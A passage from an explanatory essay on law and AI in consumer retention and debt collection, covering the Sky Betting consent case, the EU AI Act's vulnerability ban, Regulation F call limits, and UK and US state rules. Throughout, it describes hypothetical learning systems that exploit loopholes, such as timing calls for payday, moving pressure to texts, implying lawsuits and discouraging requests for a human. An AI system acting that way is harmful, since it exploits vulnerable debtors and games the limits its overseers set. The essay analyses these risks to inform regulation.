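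The act would require companies to get a customer's active acceptance before turning a free trial into a paid plan. Companies would also have to send renewal reminders and let people cancel online in a few clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Customers would have a right to reach a human. Services would have to let users switch off features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it.

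Article 10 would prohibit any online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal specifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". This would make it harder for a company to argue that, because a goodbye costs nothing, its chatbot's reply doesn't affect an economic decision. A regulator could therefore treat a reply that pressures someone into staying as an unfair commercial practice, though no court has tested that reading.

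The act would also blacklist specific dark patterns, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. This power matters because companies that test constantly will find another design that works when one is banned. Article 29 would separately prohibit designs that undermine compliance with the act's digital rules. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

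Protection for vulnerable people is narrower when companies personalize prices to retain customers. Companies often offer discounts only to customers whom software expects to leave, so those who seem likely to stay pay more. Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The company wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out, and it would have a financial reason not to, like the lender that gains by not recording hardship.

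## The Sky Betting case and the EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

A British lawsuit has tested whether a company can defend personalized marketing on the grounds that the customer consented. Between 2017 and 2019, Sky Betting and Gaming profiled a compulsive gambler, known in court as RTM, and sent him targeted offers. The High Court ruled that his consent didn't count, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses of a person's vulnerability regardless of consent.

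### How the marketing began

RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. He received no direct marketing for three months. According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Sky Betting recorded a change in his preferences on July 26 and began sending him offers two days later, though he didn't remember opting in.

The following spring, Sky Betting asked all its customers to consent again because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect. They had to scroll through new terms and a privacy notice and tick two boxes after each. According to the company's records, RTM ticked all four boxes and kept his marketing switched on. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he had ticked anything, it was to make the text go away.

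The offers continued until late 2018 or early 2019, when Sky Betting suspended RTM's account for safer-gambling reasons (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1428*). Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler’s Data, Court Rules* (2025) reports that his lawyer put his losses at more than £45,000 over almost ten years. RTM argued that the marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. No court has yet decided whether it did, because the judge left compensation for a later hearing.

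### A valuable customer or an addicted one

Sky Betting kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, including their favorite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value" (Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*). The profiles came mainly from customers' transactions, so a customer who rejected every cookie could still have had a detailed profile. Sky Betting used cookie data for advertising on social media and other websites. RTM had complained about emails, phone calls and offers on Sky Betting's own sites, and the Court of Appeal found no evidence that the company used cookie data for those.

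The company's propensity models estimated how likely a customer was to do something, such as try a side game, and its marketing team used them to monitor campaigns. The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, described "something of a continuous feedback loop" between offers and customers' responses (quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*). The judgments describe prediction models used by a marketing team, not software that learned its own policy, but a bandit algorithm choosing among offers would need much the same data and feedback.

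These systems did not separate RTM's value as a customer from his addiction. They classified him as high-value and never as risky enough for the company to stop marketing to him. The judge found that the company had set the financial triggers for stopping so high that he could not realistically have reached them on his income, even by gambling every pound he could find. Sky Betting did not challenge that finding in any of its five grounds of appeal. The Guardian reported from the trial documents that the company had also wanted to "win back" RTM.

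A rule that stops marketing after a fixed loss in pounds can protect richer customers and miss poorer ones. As an invented example, suppose the rule applies when someone loses £3,000 in a month. A customer who earns £20,000 a month and loses £3,500 stops getting offers, while one who earns £1,800 and loses all of it keeps getting them. A rule based on the share of income lost would protect the second customer, but the company would need to know each customer's income.

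Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of the most attractive high-value customers might, if complete information were available, turn out to be those most at risk. Playing often and responding quickly to offers can be signs of high value or of risk, and a reward based on spending does not train software to distinguish between them.

### The High Court's ruling on consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it. On January 23, 2025, Collins Rice ruled that RTM's consent fell short. She considered what he had actually understood and wanted, and whether he had freely chosen not to find out more. Someone who makes that choice, for example by knowingly skipping the small print, can still give valid consent.

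The judge accepted that the 2018 process gave Sky Betting fairly good grounds to think that a typical customer who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But RTM had shown that his own decisions about gambling were compromised throughout the period. She concluded that the marketing was unlawful, though she said this "may be a fine balance".

The best argument for her approach is that RTM's compulsion produced both the consent and the profit. He clicked because he wanted to get on with gambling, and the same craving made the offers effective. If consent rules exist to protect people's control over their own lives, a click like his is poor evidence of control. Sky Betting also chose to market to its customers for commercial reasons and didn't need to do so to let them gamble, so it is reasonable for the company to bear the risk that some customers can't freely agree. The Court of Appeal acknowledged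 that such a rule would give companies a strong incentive to improve their systems.

### The Court of Appeal's reversal

On April 21, 2026, the Court of Appeal allowed Sky Betting's appeal on all five grounds. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that consent is an act, such as ticking a box. The company must show that the customer performed the act and that it was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges those qualities from what the company and the customer communicated and from the company's general relationship with its customers. It doesn't consider what was in the customer's mind or whether that particular customer was vulnerable.

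Under this test, obstruction and concealment of the kind that regulators pursue as dark patterns can still invalidate consent. The EU's Court of Justice had already rejected a pre-ticked box on a lottery website and a telecom company's demand that customers fill in an extra form to refuse consent. Sky Betting itself accepted that its first method of obtaining cookie consent was inadequate.

Warby's best argument is that no company could comply with the High Court's test. If someone ticked a box while being blackmailed, the company would have broken the law with no way of knowing. Sellers of alcohol and many other businesses would face the same problem. He also found the test too vague to apply. It implied a scale for the quality of consent, with no clear units or threshold, and it meant that RTM had not consented to marketing that he wanted and perhaps craved. The law generally holds adults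 to unwise decisions if they have the mental capacity to make them.

That argument is convincing for conditions a company can't detect, but less so when the company has 500 data points on each customer and models built to predict what the customer will do next. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, had proposed a middle course, in which consent could fail if the company knew or should have known about the addiction. Warby rejected this too, partly because a company would then have to prove that a customer was not impaired, or that it had no reason to know.

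Consent judged in this way is a weak safeguard against a learning system. Warby wrote that a company can design its process to show valid consent "as a matter of general probability". A form that gives most people a fair choice would then be good enough for the 2% who can't make that choice, and the marketing may work best on those people. Consent also comes too early, because someone who agrees to personalized offers in April can't know what the software will have learned about them by December.

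Many gambling companies don't meet even the existing standards. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of Britain's licensed gambling websites were breaching the GDPR. The Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 because it had used advertising cookies without consent for seven weeks in early 2023, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

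### Fairness and what a company should know

Besides consent, the GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly, and Warby left open an argument on this point that RTM had not made. He suggested that it might be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew or should have known that a disability or outside pressure had compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code for protecting vulnerable people. He added that if a customer tells the company about such a condition, ticking a box later might not count as "unambiguous" consent.

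These remarks don't bind other courts, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks they may have made a new line of argument possible. Companies can sometimes use data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Sky Betting's lawyers conceded at trial that this can't justify marketing to a problem gambler when the company has grounds to know about the problem.

Fairness is a better test than consent for learning systems because it lets a court examine what the company could have worked out from its own data. Much depends on how courts interpret "should have known". If the phrase covers only what staff noticed, a company is safer not looking for signs of addiction. A broader reading that includes what the marketing models could have revealed would make it hard for a company that can identify its most responsive customers to claim that it couldn't have checked them for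 those signs.

A recent negligence case suggests that courts may be cautious. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who had died by suicide. The court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). According to Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, the ruling also narrows when a court will find that an operator knew of a customer's disorder. Negligence and data protection are separate areas of law, so the ruling doesn't settle the fairness argument.

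RTM's case isn't over either. His remaining claims include unfairness, but he based that claim on Sky Betting's privacy notices rather than his addiction, so the remaining claims may not test Warby's suggestion. On September 28, 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal further "in part". The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, one about whether consent has a subjective element and two about procedure, but not which of them the court will hear.

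### Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

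The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Collins Rice had the same concern, but the ban applies to how a system exploits a person's vulnerability, so a regulator doesn't have to measure the quality of anyone's consent.

**The vulnerability.** Addiction isn't on the ban's list of vulnerabilities. A gambler like RTM would have to argue that a gambling disorder is a disability, or that the software exploited his lack of money. Debtors have a clearer case, because the European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation. It excludes loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can experience it. A case against a companion app that pressures lonely users would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), the neighboring ban on manipulative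 and deceptive techniques. According to Wiggin, the law firm that represented Sky Betting in its appeal, the guidelines' examples include chatbots that exploit people's weaknesses to get them to "adopt unhealthy habits". The simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged gambling would fit this description well.

**Exploitation** means "objectively making use of" the vulnerability in a harmful way, according to another law firm, Freshfields. One example is insurance software that charges poorer people more because of their situation. The legal blog Inside Privacy also lists predatory targeting. The Commission's example is software that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. That is the closest example to debt collection, but a creditor is asking for money the person already owes, so the exploitation would have to lie in how the system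 presses for payment.

To count as material distortion, the influence must go beyond "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy, a system is likely to stay within that limit if it operates transparently, supports free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a company can break it without intending to. This matters for a learning system, which may come to frighten people even if its designers never considered doing so.

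Significant harm can be financial or psychological. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, whether harm is significant under the guidelines depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the person is, and whether small effects build up. For example, a year of alarming texts could qualify even if a single one might not.

### Applying the ban to a debt collector

The lender in the earlier example has probably broken the ban. Its software sent people in hardship urgent warnings because each one brought in £25 more than offering a payment plan, and each warning cost the debtor £50 in new borrowing and missed rent. The software makes use of people's economic situation, changes what they do, and leaves them worse off by more than the lender gains. The doubtful element is whether a £50 loss is significant, though a missed rent payment can lead to eviction, and repeated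 warnings would add to the cost.

A regulator wouldn't start with those facts. It would also have a harder task than RTM had on consent, because it would have to prove each element itself, whereas in RTM's case the company had to prove consent.

Exploitation would be difficult to prove if the software had no record of hardship. Suppose it sends a warning to anyone with several missed payments and a declined card. Among 1,000 debtors, 16 of the 20 in hardship and 24 of the 980 with savings meet that description (again, the numbers are invented).

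| | In hardship | Has savings |
|---|---|---|
| All debtors: share who get a warning | 80% | 2.4% |
| Debtors with the warning signs: share who get a warning | 100% | 100% |

The second row adjusts for the signs the software uses to find people in hardship, which removes the effect the regulator is looking for, even though the lender could correctly say that the row shows it treats people with the same payment history identically. The first row is better evidence of who gets the warnings, but the regulator could calculate it only by finding out who was in hardship. The regulator would also need to show that the software uses these signs because warnings work better on people in hardship, and not just because those people are further behind. The lender's estimates of how each group responds to a plan and a warning could help show which is true.

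Distortion is easier to establish when the message is false or breaks debt-collection rules, because such a message can't be lawful persuasion. A truthful warning is harder to classify. If a lender is about to go to court, the debtor needs to know, and may sensibly decide to pay the lender before the landlord. An experiment showing that the warning changed behavior wouldn't be enough to prove distortion, because every successful reminder changes behavior. The regulator would have to argue that choosing this wording for people who are likely to panic goes beyond informing them. The lack of transparency would help its case, because the debtor doesn't know why the warning came.

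Harm is probably the hardest element to prove. The lender sees the payment but not the missed rent, and people in hardship often miss rent anyway. The ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely", so the regulator doesn't have to wait for an eviction, but it still needs evidence that the warnings make harm more likely. The cleanest test would offer a payment plan instead to a random half of the people the software chose for a warning, and later ask both groups about rent and new loans. If plans cut the share who missed rent from 50% to 30%, the test would need about 90 people in hardship in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 16 such people among every 1,000 debtors, the lender would need more than 11,000 debtors. A large lender has that many, but Article 5 doesn't require it to run the test.

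## Debt-collection rules as limits on a learning system

To enforce the EU ban on exploiting vulnerability, a regulator has to prove exploitation, distortion and harm. Most debt-collection rules depend on simpler facts, such as the hour of a call or the number of calls that week. Software can check these facts before it acts, so a company can build many of the rules into a learning system as hard limits.

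The main US law is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which Congress passed in 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021. Both apply mainly to companies that collect debts owed to someone else, such as collection agencies. Lenders collecting their own debts are mostly exempt, and so are state tax departments. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules cover both lenders and agencies.

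| Rule | Kind of limit | What the system must observe | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: no calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. | Mask | The debtor's location and any times they have ruled out | The most stressful permitted hour |
| US: more than seven calls in seven days counts as harassment unless the collector can show otherwise | Per-person cap, counted by debt | Every call, and the date of the last conversation | Timing, texts and people with several debts |
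| US: no false threats | Mask on statements | Whether the step is lawful and the company intends it | True warnings sent to people who panic |
| US: no discussing the debt with relatives or colleagues | Mask | Who is on the line | Urging the debtor to borrow from them |
| US: opt-outs from texts and emails | Permanent stop for one number or address | Refusals in any wording | Other channels |
| US: stop on written request | Permanent stop, with narrow exceptions | Letters and emails, matched to the right account | Lawsuits |
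| US: no harassment, oppression or abuse | Outcome duty | All contacts together, and what they said | Where harassment begins |
| UK: forbearance | Outcome duty, with some masks | Income, essential spending and signs of difficulty | How much relief is enough |
| UK: Consumer Duty | Outcome duty | What happens to customers afterwards, by group | Which outcomes to measure |

A company could instead subtract the cost of breaking a rule from the reward, but then the system would break the rule whenever doing so was profitable. US debtors can sue for their losses plus up to $1,000. Suppose an illegal warning brings in an extra $25 per recipient, and one recipient in a hundred sues and wins $1,000. The expected cost is $10 per recipient before legal fees, so the system would keep sending the warning. A mask prevents this by removing the warning from the actions the system can choose, however much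 it would earn.

### What the software has to know

A program can calculate some limits on calling hours, but others depend on what the debtor says. If a debtor's phone number has a New York area code but the address is in Los Angeles, under Regulation F the collector should choose a time that is acceptable in both places, which leaves 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Los Angeles. A debtor can also rule out other times without using specific words, according to the text of the rule republished by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022). Someone who mentions working nights this week may have ruled out morning calls, and the software has to recognize that.

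The rule on threats forbids those a collector can't legally carry out or doesn't intend to carry out. A language model can't tell from a conversation what the company intends to do. One solution is to let the model mention a lawsuit only on accounts where an employee has already approved one. The Thai voice agent that speaks only approved sentences could apply such a check. Without it, a system rewarded for payment would learn that mentioning court brings in money, even if the company never sues.

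Debt collectors' texts and emails must include opt-out instructions. The CFPB's *Debt Collection Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2021) has separate sections on keeping the opt-out method simple, on fees, and on stopping after a request. A system that plans ahead also has an incentive to keep its messages tolerable, because it can no longer text a number after an opt-out. That incentive is weaker when people are too frightened to opt out.

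A debtor's written request to stop ends nearly all contact, though the collector may still confirm that it is stopping or give notice of a specific step such as a lawsuit. This removes most of a learning system's cheap actions, such as calls and messages. If the reward counts only payments, a lawsuit may then be the most valuable action left, so asking the collector to stop could make a debtor more likely to be sued. The company would have to prevent this itself, for example by requiring the same grounds for a lawsuit whether or not the debtor had asked it to stop.

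### Seven calls in seven days

Collection Advisor's *CFPB Does Not Impose Cap on Call Frequency Clarified by CFPB* explains that Regulation F sets presumptions about call frequency, although people in the industry often describe it as a cap of seven calls a week. According to the CFPB (2020), the law presumes a violation if a collector calls someone more than seven times within seven days, or within seven days after a phone conversation with them. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed to comply. Evidence about the particular case can rebut either presumption.

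Some calls don't count. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) excludes calls that fail to connect, and calls the person has agreed to in the previous week. A cautious company could treat the rest as a mask that allows a call on day $t$ only if

$$n_t \le 6 \quad \text{and} \quad t - c \ge 7,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of calls that count so far today and over the previous six days, and $c$ is the day of the last conversation. The counts run separately for each debt, so an agency with three of someone's medical bills could make 21 calls in a week. A stricter company would count by person.

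Suppose a system has learned that a debtor gets paid on Fridays. In this invented example, the debtor has a 12% chance of answering each call. A conversation brings in an average of $60 on Fridays and $10 on other days. The calls stop once the debtor answers.

| Schedule, starting on Monday | Chance of a conversation | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| One call a day | 59% | $9.51 |
| Seven calls on Friday | 59% | $35.48 |

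Both schedules use seven calls and are equally likely to reach the debtor. But with one call a day, the chance that the first answered call comes on Friday, which is payday, is only $0.88^4 \times 0.12$, or about 7%. Making all seven calls on payday brings in nearly four times as much, so a system rewarded for payment would choose that schedule. It would also collect the money before the debtor had paid for anything else.

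The schedule passes the mask but may still be illegal. The CFPB's official commentary gives seven calls in one day as an example of concentrated calling that can rebut the presumption of compliance. A company could add a limit of one call a day, but it would have to anticipate the problem or notice the pattern in its logs.

AI calls make the problem worse because they cost almost nothing. When people made the calls, as in the Dutch trials, staff time limited how often a collector rang, and many debtors received far fewer than seven calls. With AI, any call that might bring in a few cents is worth making, so a limit meant to stop the worst collectors could become the normal number of calls.

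### From calls to texts

After seven calls on Friday, the mask blocks further calls until the next Friday, but it doesn't block texts. Suppose the first text of the week brings in 50 cents on average, each later one brings in 20% less than the one before, and sending a text costs a cent. The system should keep going as long as

$$0.50 \times 0.8^{\,k-1} > 0.01,$$

where $k$ is the number of the text. The last one worth sending is the eighteenth.

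According to the CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs*, Regulation F has no numerical limit on texts or emails, but both are "communications" and most of the other rules apply to them. The general ban on harassment also applies. Under the CFPB's commentary, conduct that is acceptable on its own can break the law when combined with other conduct. In the commentary's example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in seven days and also sends a series of emails. The calls are within the limits, but the calls and emails together may amount to harassment.

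This closes the gap in law but gives a programmer no number to use. A company could choose its own, such as

$$\text{calls} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{texts} + \tfrac{1}{5}\,\text{emails} \le 7$$

in any seven days. Eighteen texts would then leave room for only one call. These weights are invented, and a court might consider even this much contact harassment, but a combined cap does stop a system from moving the same pressure to another channel.

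Hard limits can also block contact that would help. A debtor who says on Monday that she has lost her job might benefit from a call on Wednesday about a payment plan, but that call would fall within the seven-day no-call period. The exception for consent solves most of this problem, because the collector can ask on Monday for permission to call again.

### Forbearance and the Consumer Duty

The British rules put more weight on what happens to the customer. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Credit Sourcebook requires firms to treat people in arrears with forbearance, which means easing the terms, for example by freezing interest, accepting token payments for a while or allowing more time. Since November 2024, the requirement has also covered customers approaching arrears. DebtGPT, which always required some money within two weeks, lacked some of the options a British lender would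 need.

The sourcebook also sets some hard limits. Firms must not press customers to pay by borrowing more or selling their property. The Chinese lender's script, which suggested asking family and friends for money, would probably have broken this rule. Firms must also suspend recovery for a reasonable period when a debt adviser is helping the customer to agree a repayment plan, and when they know or should know that the customer lacks the mental capacity to deal with the debt. A lender could code the debt-adviser rule as a mask that blocks collection actions once the adviser makes contact, but the mental-capacity rule is harder to code because it depends partly on what the lender should have noticed.

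The Consumer Duty is broader, and has applied to products on sale since July 2023 and to those no longer sold since July 2024. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must also monitor outcomes for different groups, including vulnerable customers. If a lender's own data showed that urgent warnings raised payments only among people in hardship, the lender would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

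Monitoring how vulnerable customers fare depends on accurate records of who is vulnerable. In the earlier example with 1,000 debtors, a mask protected the ten whose hardship the lender had flagged, but ten others in hardship still got warnings that cost them £50 each. If the lender compares flagged customers with everyone else, it will find no losses from warnings in the flagged group and an average loss of about 50p in the other group, which is small enough to miss. Its report to the board would therefore show that vulnerable customers were doing well.

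A better check would survey a random sample of all debtors some weeks later about rent, food and new borrowing. That costs money, and people in the worst trouble are probably the least likely to reply. The lender can measure some outcomes more cheaply, such as the share of payment plans that fail within three months, but a customer can keep up a plan by borrowing elsewhere.

### Bright lines and outcome duties

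A bright line is a rule that anyone can apply in the same way, such as no calls after 9 p.m. Bright lines are weak against a learning system because it picks the highest-earning action still allowed. Suppose a warning to a person in hardship brings in £45 by phone, £40 by text and £35 by email, while a payment plan brings in £20. If the company bans phone warnings, the system sends texts, and if it bans those too, the system sends emails. It offers the plan only once all three are blocked, and a new channel, such as letters, could delay that further. Human collectors also look for loopholes, but software can try thousands of combinations and apply the best one to every account the next morning.

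An outcome duty covers all these versions, including any that nobody has thought of, because each costs the debtor the same £50. But the company has to discover that loss and trace it to the warning before the system sends many more. A lender that reviews its outcomes every quarter could let a new tactic run for three months.

Call limits and outcome duties also differ in who can enforce them. Under the US law, a debtor can use phone records to count eight calls and sue. Phone records can't show that a text led someone to miss the rent, and British customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, though they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Outcome duties therefore depend heavily on a regulator with the staff to request data.

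It makes sense to use fixed rules to bar collections software from doing anything known to be harmful, and to monitor outcomes for harms the rules miss. In New York's tax system, for example, more rules like the published ones would not have shown whether taxpayers could afford to pay.

### A weaker federal regulator

Regulation F is still in force, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces it alongside the Federal Trade Commission, was running short of money in December 2025 while it rewrote several of its lending rules, according to Law360's *Where Things Stand At The CFPB As Funding Dries Up* (2025). By July 2026, the bureau was planning an active period of rulemaking "despite limited staffing", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

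The bureau may also supervise fewer collectors. Since 2013 it has been able to examine agencies that take in more than $10 million a year from collecting consumer debts. The CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Debt Collection Market* (August 2025) asked for information on whether to propose changing that threshold. The National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Federation of America opposed any change. If the threshold rose, agencies that fell below it would still have to follow the same rules, but federal examiners could no longer ask to see how their software chooses whom to call.

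Debtors can still sue, but lawsuits work best for rules whose violations debtors can detect themselves. A debtor can't see that the software times its calls for payday across thousands of people, or that it sends its sternest texts to people whose cards were declined. An examiner with access to the logs could see both patterns.

### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

Some states are adding rules about the software itself. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that companies use to materially influence important decisions about people, and it gives those people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

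Until late 2026, it was unclear how far the Act reached into debt collection. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, listed loans, money transfers, bank accounts, check cashing and installment plans as financial services. The adopted rules expressly add loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They also set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

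The Act's main protections apply after an "adverse outcome", a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts someone's access to a service. Refusing a payment plan probably qualifies, but calling at 6 p.m. instead of noon almost certainly doesn't. Sending a stern text instead of offering a plan is harder to classify, because the debtor never learns that the software could have offered one.

Under the August draft, a company had 30 days after an adverse outcome to tell the person what it had decided, why, and what part the software had played. The notice had to include any score the company had relied on, and identify any inference it had relied on and the data behind it. A debtor might then read that the lender refused her a plan because a declined card and three missed payments had given her a risk score of 71. The notice would thus reveal the signals that a system can use to find people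 in hardship.

None of this prohibits any of the system's actions or limits how often it can take them. The new Act also drops the risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews that its predecessor would have required, according to Receivables Management Association International's *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*. A human reviewer can correct an unfair refusal but sees only one file at a time, and showing that refusals fall mostly on people in hardship requires data on many debtors.

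### Lenders' objections

The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a response to the August draft, objected to treating referral of an overdue credit card account to collections as an adverse outcome. The lenders' group argued that the borrower had already lost access by not paying, and that a referral is routine administration of an existing debt. It wanted the Act to cover only decisions about who gets a service. This is a fair reading of "access", but the Act's provision on creditor notices refers to consequential decisions about "the servicing" of credit, as quoted in IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations*. The adopted definition also counts against the lenders' reading.

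The association's best argument is that lenders typically use these models to send fewer accounts to collections. If using a model brings extra duties, a lender might drop it and refer everyone as soon as they fall behind. The 9% fall in warrants in New York in the first year makes the claim about fewer referrals plausible. The claim that lenders might drop their models is less convincing, because a model that refers fewer people also produces fewer notices. Referring everyone is also expensive, since agencies usually keep a share of what they collect.

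The group also asked Colorado to recognize that a documented, consistently applied rule, such as a fixed number of missed payments, can show that software did not materially influence a decision. An exemption for documented rules should depend on where the rules came from. It makes sense for a rule that a manager wrote, but IBM's system in New York learned its policy from data and then output it as a list of rules, which staff could also document and apply consistently.

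Lenders have a stronger case on timing. Colorado had adopted the rules by December 2, about a month before the Act takes effect, but the association had asked for nine to twelve months. One of its members estimated that complying for employment decisions alone would take four to six months and cost more than $200,000, to cover 10 to 15 decisions a year. A collector that makes millions of decisions would spread such costs over far more of them, but it might also need many more human reviewers.

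The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and leaves its terms undefined. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations urged the state to strengthen the rules. A focus on intentional violations would also miss cases where a learning system targets people in ways nobody intended. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and if a violation seems curable, the company may get 60 days to fix it.

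### California's route to a human

California's AB 1609, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the law. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. It can't present a customer service chatbot as human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

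For a chatbot, this rule works as an action mask. Once a customer asks for a person, the chatbot may only connect them or offer an appointment. But the customer has to ask, and a system rewarded for settling cases by itself might learn replies that discourage people from asking. The law also doesn't expressly prohibit automated texts while a customer waits for an appointment.

The law never mentions debt collection. A large bank's credit card customer could probably use it to talk about arrears, but someone who owes money to a collection agency isn't obviously the agency's customer. The definition of services excludes those with a free option, which may leave out many companion apps. Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act partly fills this gap by requiring safeguards against simulated emotional dependence, but only for young users.

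Business groups opposed an earlier, stricter version of AB 1609. CalChamber (2026) complained that it covered even free services and allowed no hold longer than five minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid. Lobbyists at one point asked for a limit of up to an hour, according to Government Technology. The final law met many of these objections with a 15-minute limit, an appointment option and emergency exceptions. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who authored the bill, argued that people often spend hours in automated systems without getting help. Software suppliers are already adapting. Zendesk, for example, has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

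Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a debtor better treatment. In China, for example, human callers rang borrowers' parents. A transfer helps a debtor in hardship only if the employee can pause payments or reduce them and doesn't earn more by refusing.

### Artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A collector generally needs a person's prior consent to use one on a call to their mobile phone. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 for willful violations. Unlike the debt-collection law, the Act also covers lenders that collect their own debts.

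The consent requirement does little to limit these calls, because a borrower who gives a lender a mobile number on a loan application has usually consented to calls about that loan. If the borrower later withdraws consent, the software should permanently stop AI calls to them. The ruling has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the commission's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now decide that the Act, which was written for recordings, doesn't cover an AI that holds a conversation.

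The voice rule doesn't restrict an AI that negotiates in writing. This rule and the limit on calls give collectors a reason to move their AI systems to text, where experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI has its largest advantage over human persuaders.

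## Proposals to change what the system is rewarded for

The rules on calls, threats and artificial voices don't change the reward, so frightening people in ways the rules allow can still earn the system reward. Researchers have therefore proposed changing the reward or the training to remove the gain from frightening people or getting them hooked. Each of the four proposals below requires a company to measure something it probably doesn't measure now.

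### Penalizing changes in what people want

A retention system can keep people engaged by giving them what they like, or by shifting their tastes toward things that keep them engaged longer. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make shifting tastes unprofitable. Their system scores each item a user picks by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones ($u_t$), the ones the user started with ($u_0$), and the ones the user would have developed if a recommender had shown items at random ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). It maximizes the expected total of

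$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the value of the item under those preferences and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the other two scores count.

As an invented example, suppose an app has spent six months steering a player from puzzles toward slot games.

| | Value to the player now | Value when the player joined | Value if the app had shown random games | Total |
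|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot game | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Puzzle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A system that counts only current engagement offers the slot game, while one that weights all three scores equally offers the puzzle and has less incentive to steer the player.

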